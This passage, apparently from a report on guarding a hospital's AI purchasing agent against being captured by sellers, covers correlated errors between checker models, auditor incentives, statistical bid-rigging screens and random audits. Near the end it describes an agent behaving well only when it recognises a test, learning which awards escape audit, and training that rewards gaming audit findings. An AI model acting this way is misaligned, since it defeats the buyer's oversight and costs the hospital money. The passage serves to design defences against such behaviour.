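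Two checkers might each recognise 80% of captured awards. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they are instead both right on 72% and both wrong on 12%, they agree on 84%, and CAPA is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. This equals r in the earlier formula, as it always does when equally accurate checkers give plain yes-or-no answers.

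Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A checker may therefore be lenient towards an agent from another developer if the two models are similar. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, while random guessing would give 33%. Among 349 models on another set, it was 42%, while guessing would give 13%.

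Sharing a developer explained surprisingly little of the agreement on wrong answers. In the first set, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13.5 points more often. In the larger set the effects were closer in size, at 6.6 points for a shared company, 7.6 for a shared architecture and about 5 for high accuracy. A hospital that picks the two best models may therefore get two that make very similar mistakes.

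Two developers may sell the same model under different brands. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

### Results on newer models

Most of those models date from 2024 or earlier, but later studies have found the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The two-checker formula gives a similar result. Two judges with an error rate of 8% and r = 0.56 are both wrong in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

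Among the leading models, pairing models from different developers made no measurable difference to error correlation. The correlation averaged 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open-weight one, it averaged only 0.07.

Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

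n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. However large n becomes, the result never exceeds 1/r, so at r = 0.56 no number of checkers is worth more than 1.8 independent ones. Six leading models were worth 1.9, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine judges from seven model families, whose votes were worth about two independent ones.

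A weaker model can thus be a better second checker. Suppose the hospital's first checker misses 20% of captured awards. Adding a second leading model with the same miss rate and r = 0.56 would leave 7.8 captured awards undetected. Adding a small model that missed 35% but had r = 0.07 would leave only 5, though it would probably raise more false alarms. Low correlation alone doesn't make a checker useful, since a coin toss also has independent errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the mixed panel's majority vote was more accurate than the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok on one dataset (71% against 68%) but less accurate on the other (91.5% against 93.3%).

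Running one model several times helps little. When Li and Hai took a majority vote over three runs of the same model, the average loss barely changed. They also calculated a limit for larger panels of different models. Given the average dependence they measured between open-weight models from different families, a majority vote of checkers that were each right 80% of the time would still be wrong about 14% of the time, however many checkers voted.

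Checkers from other developers may help least with price estimates, because these resemble forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes everyone wrong at once. Still, if the hospital's agent estimates a fair price at 44,000 euros, a checker from another developer may well give a similar figure. Comparing the price with past invoices would be a better test.

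A second developer's model is still a better checker than the purchasing agent itself, even if the two share some weaknesses. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of picking the best of several answers from a model. On problems from a mathematics contest, review by other models achieved all of the possible improvement, while a model that scored its own answers gained almost nothing on any test. Contest problems are easier to check than an award, however, because they have one correct answer.

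### An older lesson from software engineering

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs, a method called N-version programming. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. To test whether they do, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

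Each program first had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all of them on one million more and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on some inputs, as many as eight programs failed together. At the 99% confidence level, the researchers rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

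This is probably because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the students gave very similar answers. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce shared failures. Some supporters of the method attacked the original experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

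Checker models have the same problem, because a captured award that closely resembles an honest one is hard for any developer's model to recognise. The 1986 paper also reports that supporters of N-version programming had argued that each version could be less reliable because the vote would catch the errors. One even suggested buying programs from hobbyists by mail order. The hospital might be similarly tempted to settle for a cheap purchasing agent because a checker reviews its awards, and it should resist doing so.

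The method is attracting interest again because AI has made extra versions cheap to produce (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026), but the lower cost does not make the versions any more independent.

### How long a test of the checker stays valid

The hospital can measure p and r itself. Its staff alter 100 past purchases so that each contains a known case of capture, then run two checkers on them. If each checker misses 20 cases, both should miss about 4 of the same cases if they are independent, and about 12 if r = 0.5. The test should include different kinds of capture, because Hossain and colleagues found that when one group of judges shares a particular weakness, majority votes can become less reliable even as average correlation falls.

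The result may not last, because developers keep changing their models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had models from five developers decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. The first round, in September 2025, included four models. A year later, two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service.

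The fourth model, GPT-4.1, still had the same name and version date, and Facchini sent it the same prompts, but its overall pattern of bias had changed. The advantage for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, although that change alone could have been chance. The replacement models all favoured elite founders too, but to different degrees. DeepSeek's old model mainly gave those founders more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have missed most of the new model's bias.

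Customers may get little warning of such changes. Facchini found that developers and hosting services promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, and that no contract guaranteed a stable model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests that used one Gemini model's name to its successor.

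A change to either the agent or the checker can alter r, so the hospital should repeat the test after every announced update and about once a month to catch unannounced ones. An open-weight checker on the hospital's own computers would change only when the hospital changed it. Its errors may also be less correlated, which makes it attractive as a second checker even if it is less capable.

### Whether a second official helps

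Many organisations already require two people to approve a decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. Laboratory experiments give little support to the intuitive idea that two officials are harder to bribe than one. Schickora found in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* that requiring two officials increased corruption. The officials discussed their decisions in pairs, and the wish for profit dominated those discussions.

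Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* lists two experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which it reduced it. The experiment that found a reduction, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's *Do two bribe less than one?* (2019), added the second person on the briber's side. This reduced bribes when the game was repeated but made no difference in a single round. So none of the three experiments shows that adding a second official makes officials harder to bribe.

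These games used small groups of volunteers, who didn't risk their careers as real officials do, but they still suggest how to set up a checker. Schickora's officials could talk each other into taking the money, so the hospital should prevent the agent and the checker from exchanging messages or sharing notes.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

The company that sells and configures a checker wants to keep its customers, even though the checker itself has no career or money at stake. If the vendor of the purchasing agent also chooses the checker, it has a reason to pick one that seldom objects. The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

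Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to take measurements. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. Despite these safeguards, plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that auditors made up some of the readings.

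Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose half the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
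- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how well its readings matched those of the engineers.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a random sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

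Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

The researchers measured pollution at all the plants about six months after the last audit visit and found that the new system had also led plants to cut it by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

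The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Paying more for a checker that nobody tests might also achieve little.

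The hospital can copy all four parts. Its internal auditors, who do not answer to the purchasing department, would approve several checkers and have a program assign one at random to each award after the agent has picked a winner. A seller could then no longer test its bid in advance against a known checker. The hospital would pay a fixed fee per award from the audit budget, whatever the checker's verdict.

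To test the checkers, the hospital can mix altered purchases with real ones and have people review some of the awards that the checkers passed. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The hospital can do this easily by altering a copy of an old purchase, whereas Gujarat's regulator would have had to pollute a river to test its auditors this way. The supplier's bonus should depend on both missed captures and false alarms, because a bonus for catches alone would reward a checker that flagged everything.

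## Statistical screens on prices and awards

A statistical screen compares many awards and marks the unusual ones for investigation, whereas a checker model judges one award at a time. Capture that costs the hospital group money must show up in what the group pays or receives, even if the purchasing agent and the seller write nothing suspicious. In the transcript example, the messages for 24 captured awards contained nothing suspicious, but each award cost 4,000 euros too much.

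### Signs of a captured buyer and of a cartel

Economists developed most screens to catch bid-rigging cartels, but a captured buyer can produce several of the same warning signs.

| Warning sign | With a captured buyer | With colluding sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Prices above an outside benchmark | The agent accepts a high offer | All the offers are high |
| One supplier wins a large share of awards | The agent keeps choosing it | The sellers have divided the market |
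| Only one offer arrives | Rivals cannot qualify, or expect to lose | Rivals have agreed to stay away |
| The winner beats its closest rival by very little | Someone leaked the rival's offer or nudged the scores | Less typical, as losers often keep clear of the winning price |
| Only one supplier can meet the specification | Whoever wrote it favours that supplier | Unlikely without help from the buyer's side |
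| The price rises after the award | The agent or an employee approves the increase | Unlikely without help from the buyer's side |

Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2025), in *Public procurement cartels*, warn that single-bid tenders can be a side effect of corruption, because favouring a well-connected supplier can shut the others out. Tailored specifications and price rises after the award are clearer signs of a problem on the buyer's side. To find them, the hospital can count how many known suppliers meet each requirement and compare the final amount paid with the award price. These signs may still have an innocent explanation, such as a scanner's spare part that has only one manufacturer.

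A supplier may win a large share of awards simply because its prices are low. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes a way to distinguish this from collusion by looking at very close contests. If bidders compete, a narrow winner should be no more likely than a narrow loser to be the current supplier. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati agreed to let each school district's current milk supplier win. About 80% of narrow winners there were current suppliers, compared with about 20% of narrow losers. In Ohio auctions outside that area, the two shares were nearly equal.

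The hospital can apply the same idea to its agent's scores. Suppose 40 contests between a current supplier and a challenger end less than a point apart. An unbiased evaluator should pick the current supplier in about 20 of them. If the agent picks the current supplier in 32, the probability that an unbiased evaluator would do so at least that often is about 1 in 11,000.

### The price-gap test

The most direct screen for capture compares what the hospital paid with what it should have paid. A program first estimates the expected price of each award from old invoices, catalogue prices and other hospitals' purchases, adjusting for quantity, delivery terms and date. The purchasing agent should have no part in this, since Fazekas and colleagues note that corrupt buyers may inflate their estimates to hide overpricing. The program then calculates the gap for each award:

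gap = (price paid − expected price) ÷ expected price.

A contract for 44,000 euros with an expected price of 40,000 has a gap of 10%. Honest awards also have gaps, because no estimate is exact. In Fazekas and colleagues' data on contracts won by cartel members, the ratio of the final price to the buyer's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.15. If the hospital's estimates are equally noisy, and honest gaps follow a normal distribution around zero, about a quarter of honest awards will cost at least 10% more than expected. Flagging every award with a gap of 10% or more would catch 30 of the 60 captured awards, but it would also flag about 490 honest ones.

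Averaging the gaps across each supplier's awards reveals the overpayment, because random errors tend to cancel out and a steady overcharge remains. The standard error, which measures how much a supplier's average gap varies by chance, is 15% divided by the square root of the number of awards that supplier has won.

| Awards to one supplier | Standard error of the average gap | Chance that an honest supplier averages 10% or more |
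|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 1 in 15 |
| 20 | 3.4% | 1 in 700 |
| 40 | 2.4% | 1 in 80,000 |
| 60 | 1.9% | 1 in 8 million |

Testing many suppliers at once produces false alarms. Suppose the hospital has 100 suppliers with 20 awards each, and three of them receive all 60 captured awards. If the hospital wants no more than a 5% chance of wrongly flagging any supplier, it can flag only those whose average gap exceeds 11%. It would have a 38% chance of catching each captured supplier after one year. Two years of data would allow a lower threshold and raise that chance to 82%.

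A flag only starts an investigation, so the hospital can use a less strict threshold. At 6.9%, it would flag about two honest suppliers a year and two or three of those that had captured its agent. The hospital could then replay the flagged suppliers' negotiations under a rival's name to help tell whether the agent is biased or the product is expensive.

The test works only if capture is concentrated. If the 60 captured awards were spread evenly over all suppliers, each supplier's average gap would rise by just 0.3%. Even if the hospital pooled all its awards into one group, it would need more than eleven years of purchases for a gap that small to reach three standard errors. The hospital can also group the data in other ways, such as comparing awards before and after a change of settings, or grouping bids written with the same model.

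The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. A rise in the price of rubber would push up every glove contract at once and make an honest glove supplier look as if it had captured the agent. A seller that delivers worse goods at the normal price would show no price gap, so the hospital also needs to track returns and late deliveries.

### Screens tested on known cartels

Researchers have mostly validated screens on cartels that authorities had already exposed. *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels* (Huber, Imhof and Ishii, 2022) covers construction tenders in Okinawa, where Japan's competition authority sanctioned 152 firms. The cartel fixed only the winner's price, and the other members then submitted somewhat higher bids. In the largest class of contracts, the standard deviation of the bids was typically 0.4% of their average before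 the investigation and 5.2% after Japan tightened its competition law.

Huber and colleagues trained models on several such measures, including the distance between the two lowest bids. The models correctly classified 88% to 97% of Okinawa tenders not used in training. When the researchers trained their best method on Swiss tenders and tested it on Japanese ones, or the reverse, it was right 82% to 87% of the time. Okinawa announced its maximum price in advance, which brought honest bids closer together and made them resemble rigged Swiss bids. Comparing each measure with the average for that country raised accuracy to between 85% and 90%.

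García Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) studied seven cartels in five countries. Fazekas and colleagues report that the 2022 study's models were 81% to 95% accurate on individual cartels and 82% to 86% accurate on all seven combined.

Fazekas and colleagues ran a much broader test, covering 73 cartels in seven European countries. They compared contracts that convicted firms won during the cartel with those they won afterwards. The table shows results for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees.

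| What the model had to classify | Correct | Honest contracts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Other contracts, from a mix of known cartels | 84% | 11.5% |
| Contracts of cartels absent from the training data | 72% | 43% |
| Contracts from a country absent from the training data | 69% | 20% |

The drop for unknown cartels matters most, because a buyer rarely knows in advance which cartel it faces. Calling every contract honest would have been right 58% of the time, so 72% accuracy is a modest improvement. At a false-alarm rate of 43%, the hospital would have to investigate more than 800 honest awards a year.

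Hospitals should be especially wary of screens developed for roadbuilding. Hermstrüwer and Imhof trained models mainly on construction cartels. The models correctly classified nearly 90% of bids in Finland but did worse than chance on bids to supply school milk in Ohio, where the cartel had worked mainly by keeping bidders away and so left few bids to analyse. Hermstrüwer and Imhof warn that a model that excels in construction could mislead buyers in healthcare.

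These studies also measured collusion among sellers, so their error rates are weak evidence of how well a screen detects captured software. The hospital can get a better estimate by raising a few suppliers' prices by 10% in a copy of its old data and counting how often the screen flags those suppliers.

### Tests that competing bidders should pass

Some screens flag bids that would make no sense for a competing firm, whatever its costs. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found that losing bids very close to the winning one were surprisingly rare in Japanese public works auctions. If no rival ever comes within 1% of a firm's winning bids, the firm could charge 1% more and still win the same contracts. A competing firm would raise its bids until it began to lose contracts.

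Let D(0) be the share of auctions a firm wins, and D(ρ) the share it would win if it raised every bid by a fraction ρ. Competition requires

(1 + ρ) × D(ρ) ≤ D(0).

If a firm that wins 20% of its auctions is bidding competitively, bidding 1% higher should reduce its win rate to 19.8% or less. If it would still win 20%, some of its bids were not competitive.

A second test is whether firms could have profited by bidding less. In the city of Tsuchiura, bidding 2% less would have raised a firm's chance of winning from about 23% to 66%. Only a firm with a profit margin of about 3% or less would have had good reason not to do so. But the thinner a firm's margin, the more it gains from raising its bids slightly, so the two tests together rule out more than either does alone. Assuming that firms add at least 2.5% to their costs, Chassang and colleagues calculate that at most 40% of the Tsuchiura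 bids were competitive.

The tests covered about 7,100 city auctions and 78,000 national ones. Of the 30 most active firms in each group, 18 city bidders and 24 national bidders had made at least some non-competitive bids. Failing a test does not prove collusion, since a firm may have misjudged its rivals. The tests also assume that winning one contract does not change the cost of the next. Still, bidding in three industries looked more competitive after the authorities investigated them, which suggests that the tests do detect cartels.

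Even strong statistical evidence seldom wins a court case. Chassang and Ortner (2022) explain in *Regulating Collusion* that since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, American plaintiffs have needed evidence of a plausible agreement before a court will let them demand documents. They think failing a test that firms almost always pass when they are competing might meet that standard.

Pakistan's competition commission is similarly cautious with its new AI-based Bid Rigging Detection System, which looks for suspicious patterns in public tenders worth an estimated $60 billion a year. According to Daily Pakistan, an alert is not conclusive evidence, and the commission must independently verify each case, gather supporting evidence and review the law before it considers enforcement. The hospital needs less proof to act on its own purchases, since it can invite another bidder or have a person negotiate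 the next contract without accusing anyone.

### When the benchmark is inflated too

The price-gap test finds only overpayments that other buyers have avoided. Fazekas and colleagues point out that a cartel's prices may look normal if the comparison group is corrupt. AI buyers could create the same problem without corruption. If most hospitals use similar agents, and sellers learn that these agents split the difference after a high opening quote, every hospital may pay 10% too much. The benchmark then includes the overcharge, so the measured gap is zero. If only half the comparison prices are inflated, a hospital overpaying by 10% will measure a gap of 4.8%, and it will need more than four times as many awards to detect that gap as clearly as a 10% gap.

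Adding more hospitals' prices to the comparison does not help if their agents have the same weakness. The hospital needs some prices that no such agent negotiated. It can use prices from before it introduced its agent, though these become less useful as costs change. It can also estimate costs from materials, labour and transport.

A more reliable method is to choose some purchases at random, buy them through sealed bids without negotiation, and compare the prices with what the agent pays elsewhere. With 40 such awards, the standard error is about 2.4%, so a general overcharge of 10% would be easy to detect. The comparison would not show why the agent pays more, and it would miss a problem that affects only 3% of awards. Sellers that collude could also inflate the sealed bids.

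### Sellers who know the test

Sellers may change their bids to avoid being flagged while still overcharging. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (2023), Kawai and Nakabayashi identified 242 Japanese construction firms whose bids looked non-competitive. They wrote to a random selection of them, explaining the test and the result. Afterwards, the test no longer detected collusion among the firms that had received letters, but still did among the rest.

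The firms had probably hidden their collusion rather than stopped it. Neither their prices nor the quality of their proposals changed significantly, and a larger share of bidders bid above the maximum price, so they could not win. A different test still found signs of collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that regulators should be careful about sharing such details with firms.

Chassang and colleagues are more optimistic about robust tests, citing a theoretical result that such tests always leave cartels worse off, even when members know about them and adapt. For example, a cartel can fill the suspicious gap with close losing bids, but then each loser could have won by bidding slightly less, which may fail another test. The result does not imply that collusion will stop, so it is consistent with what happened in Japan.

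A threshold can limit the hospital's losses even if sellers know it. Suppose the three captured suppliers learn that the hospital flags an average gap above 6.9%. Because chance could push them over that threshold, each would have to limit its overcharge to about 2.6% to keep the yearly risk of a flag at 10%. The hospital's annual loss would fall from 240,000 euros to about 62,000.

Sellers could get around this limit by bidding through several companies, each with too few awards to test, or by winning at a normal price and raising it later. The hospital should therefore group suppliers by owner and recalculate each gap from the final amount it paid.

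## Random human audits of awards

In a random audit, people fully review awards that the hospital group has chosen at random, so even an award that passed every other safeguard may be reviewed. A seller who knows how large a price gap triggers an investigation can stay just below it, but that doesn't exempt the award from a random audit.

Random audits can deter people from capturing awards, catch individual cases, and measure how much capture remains. A programme can do well at one of these and badly at another, so the hospital needs to know which it is paying for.

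### What 100 audits can find

Suppose capture affects a share c of awards, and reviewers recognise a share s of the captured awards they see. The chance that n audits reveal at least one case is

1 − (1 − cs)ⁿ.

At the hospital's 3% rate of capture, 100 audits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case if reviewers always recognise capture, and about a 78% chance if they recognise it half the time.

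| Awards audited per year | Chance of finding any, if reviewers recognise all | Chance of finding any, if they recognise half | Average number found, if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 26% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 78% | 53% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 1.5 |
| 200 | over 99% | 95% | 3 |

Random audits are much better at revealing that capture exists than at recovering overcharges. If reviewers recognise half of the captured awards they audit, 100 audits a year would identify about 6,000 of the 240,000 euros in annual overcharges.

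The total number of awards hardly affects the chance of finding a case. A buyer with 20,000 awards and the same rate of capture would also need about 100 audits for a 95% chance of finding one. But a seller considering one overcharge cares about the share of awards that auditors review, which would be 5% at the hospital and only 0.5% at the larger buyer. A larger buyer therefore needs more audits to achieve the same deterrence.

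An audit of 100 awards gives only a rough estimate of how many awards are captured. If the reviewers make no mistakes and find three captured awards, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the hospital's annual loss could be from about 50,000 to 680,000 euros. Finding no captured awards is only mildly reassuring, because a true rate just under 3% would still produce that result one time in 20.

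Reviewers' mistakes also distort the estimate. If they call a share a of audited awards captured, and wrongly accuse a share f of honest ones, the corrected rate is

c = (a − f) / (s − f).

With s = 50% and f = 1%, reviewers would report capture in about 2.5% of audits. The formula corrects this to 3%, but the hospital can't use it to identify which accusations are false, and about two in five would be. To estimate s and f, the hospital can slip altered copies of old purchases into the reviewers' files, as it would when testing a checker model.

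Even if reviewers made no mistakes, the hospital would struggle to show through random audits that another safeguard works. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the capture rate from 3% to 1.5%, it would need to audit about 1,500 awards before adding the safeguard and 1,500 after, which would be most of its awards.

### Roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports the best-known field experiment on audits. It covered 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a road with money from a national programme. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In the experiment, 283 of the villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, were told before construction that their project was certain to be audited. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

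Olken had a team of engineers, separate from the auditors, measure the result. The engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyed local prices and wages. They also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost without any theft. The gap between a village's accounts and the engineers' estimate fell from 27.7% of spending to 19.2%. For the roads alone, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it met the threshold once Olken included related works such as culverts and retaining walls.

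The villages had reported accurate prices and exaggerated the quantities. A hospital reviewer who only compared prices would miss this kind of fraud, so an audit should include counting the boxes of gloves in the storeroom.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and few if any would have supported a prosecution. Officials facing an audit also gave more project jobs to their relatives, and the auditors did not check hiring. Village heads who were due for re-election within two years responded most, presumably because they had more to lose, and missing spending in their villages fell to about 6%.

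Each audit cost about $335 and reduced missing spending by about $468. Olken suspected that auditing a quarter or half of the projects might achieve most of the benefit for much less money.

### Brazil's audit lotteries

Evidence on lower audit rates comes from Brazil, where the federal comptroller began using a national lottery's machinery in 2003 to choose which municipalities to audit. In May 2009 the comptroller publicly drew 120 municipalities and announced that 30 of them would be audited a year later. The 120 municipalities therefore had an annual audit risk of about 25%, compared with roughly 5% elsewhere.

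*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) found that a higher risk of being audited cut the share of purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15 percentage points, from 32%. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 25 points. Most of the reduction came from purchasing methods that let officials limit who could bid. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with and changed little.

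The same increase in risk had no measurable effect on health services, even though 63% of surveyed households said their local health post was not usually open during the required hours. Zamboni and Litschig suggest that this is because a purchasing official leaves a paper trail and can go to prison, whereas a health worker can dispute a patient's account and risks at most dismissal. If they are right, random audits of an AI agent will deter people only to the extent that the log can prove what they did.

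The study could not check whether officials moved their corruption to later years or to money that federal auditors do not examine. A supplier might similarly behave well during the award and recover the money through later price changes, so the hospital should audit some contracts again when they end.

Being audited also changes behaviour, though less dramatically. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, compared municipalities that the lottery had picked before with those it was picking for the first time. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action against officials 20% more likely. In places with local media, an audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by a similar amount, 7.5%. Avis and colleagues repeat a political blog's story about a mayor who left town in a small plane after the radio announced a neighbouring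 mayor's arrest.

In their model, 72% of the reduction comes from officials' fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences. Audits did not reduce mere mismanagement, such as badly completed documents. The hospital could cheaply publicize its audits, as radio did, by telling every supplier how many awards it audited, what it found and how much money it recovered.

### How audits in Chile discouraged auctions

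Audits can also make purchasing worse. In 2011 and 2012, Chile's comptroller used a secret score to help decide which public bodies to audit. Bodies just above a cutoff were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to face an audit than similar ones just below it. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) used this difference to measure how audits affected later purchases.

Bodies above the cutoff reduced the share of their spending that went through auctions by about 7 to 9 percentage points and bought more through direct contracts with suppliers they chose. They justified over half of the extra direct contracts as emergencies, the excuse most open to abuse. Competition fell, and more contracts went to suppliers that had sold to the same body before. The effect was about half as large in the second year.

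The likely cause was the auditors' checklist, which contained 53 possible checks for auctions but only four to seven for direct contracts, because an auction has more steps. In 105 contract audits that the comptroller recorded in detail, auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and detected twice as many infractions. Audited buyers seem to have learned that auctions, the more open method, were more likely to get them into trouble. Although formal penalties were rare, 73% of purchasing officers in a survey by Gerardino and colleagues rated the overall consequences of an infraction as at least as bad as losing 5% of a year's income.

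The hospital could easily make the same mistake. If its agent can either invite several suppliers or mark an order as urgent and ask only one, inviting several will create more records and therefore more possible faults. Gerardino and colleagues suggest auditing an equal number of steps for each method, checking the justification for using the simpler one, and auditing simpler purchases more often. When an order was marked as urgent, the hospital's reviewer should first check whether it really was.

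### Deterrence when the agent fears nothing

The threat of an audit seems to account for most of the fall in missing spending in Indonesia. Missing spending fell just as much in villages where the auditors came only after the engineers had measured the road as in those they had also visited during construction. A purchasing agent doesn't face personal consequences such as losing an election, so this evidence of deterrence applies only to the people and firms around it.

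If the hospital audits 100 of its 2,000 awards and reviewers recognise half the captured ones, each captured award has a 2.5% chance of detection. The 160,000-euro penalty for a seller calculated earlier is based on this figure. If a supplier overcharges on 20 captured awards in a year, there is about a 40% chance that reviewers detect at least one, and the hospital can then examine the other 19. The operator of the agent, whether an outside vendor or the hospital's own staff, also has reason to fear an audit if it must answer for the result.

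An audit can change the agent itself only by leading to its correction or replacement. This can be worth more than correcting a person, because a software fault may affect many awards at once. If one biased setting causes all 60 captures, finding a single capture and fixing the setting saves 240,000 euros a year.

The hospital should spread its audits over the year. If 3% of awards are captured and reviewers recognize half of the captured awards they audit, they need about 67 audits on average to find a case. At 100 evenly spaced audits a year, that takes about eight months. If they did all the audits in December, a fault that began in January would run for almost a year before reviewers could find it.

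The operator can repeat Chile's mistake by retraining the agent to reduce the number of audit findings. Such training rewards whatever lowers that number, which could include labelling more orders as urgent or writing more convincing justifications. The operator should instead identify and remove the cause of each finding. The hospital can also withhold some audit results from the operator and use them to check whether capture has really fallen.

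### Whether the agent can recognise an audit

An agent could behave well only when it detects a test. This is a serious problem for staged purchases, in which the hospital invents a supplier and watches what its agent does. The agent may recognize the test because the supplier has no trading history or its offer looks like an obvious trap.

Auditing finished awards largely avoids the problem of an agent behaving well only when it detects an audit. If the hospital draws the sample after the agent has made its choice, nothing in the purchase can reveal whether it will be audited. To be sure of behaving well on the audited purchases, the agent would have to behave well on all of them. Chile's comptroller likewise usually examined completed contracts from the previous three years.

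The agent may still learn which kinds of award auditors never choose. If the hospital audits only contracts above 20,000 euros, an agent that keeps notes or learns from past results could favour a seller on smaller ones. Brazil's audit lotteries had a similar gap, since a municipality that had just been audited was exempt from the next several draws. The hospital should include every award in the draw, even those to suppliers it has recently audited.

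If reviewers question the agent or replay its decision, it may recognise the audit and behave differently. They should therefore base their findings on the log and on what the supplier delivered, and use replays only as supporting evidence.

The draw must be hard to rig. The hospital can give each award a number, combine it with the winning numbers of a public lottery held after the award, and hash the result. Reviewers then audit the awards with the lowest hashes. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and no administrator can influence the selection without controlling the lottery. The list of awards should come from the payment records, since an award left out of the purchasing log would otherwise never be drawn.

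### The reviewer's time and judgement

According to Fakti.bg, checking one public procurement procedure takes Bulgaria's National Audit Office between two days and more than a week. At two to five working days each, the hospital's 100 full audits would take 200 to 500 working days, or roughly one to two full-time jobs. The hospital's purchases may be simpler than the Bulgarian ones, but auditors looking for capture also have to check more than whether the buyer followed the law.

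The Bulgarian office expects to halve that time with an AI system called ODIS, which it plans to use actively from 2027. ODIS collects the public documents, suggests answers to the auditors' questions with references, and flags possible breaches of the law. The auditors decide whether a breach has occurred. The expected time saving has shrunk somewhat, since the Bulgarian news agency BTA had reported that the pilot version could cut an audit from four days to one.

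Such help carries a risk of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. The unanimous approvals in Hefei and the matching passages in the White Sands dispute may be examples, but it is unclear what those reviewers would have concluded without the help.

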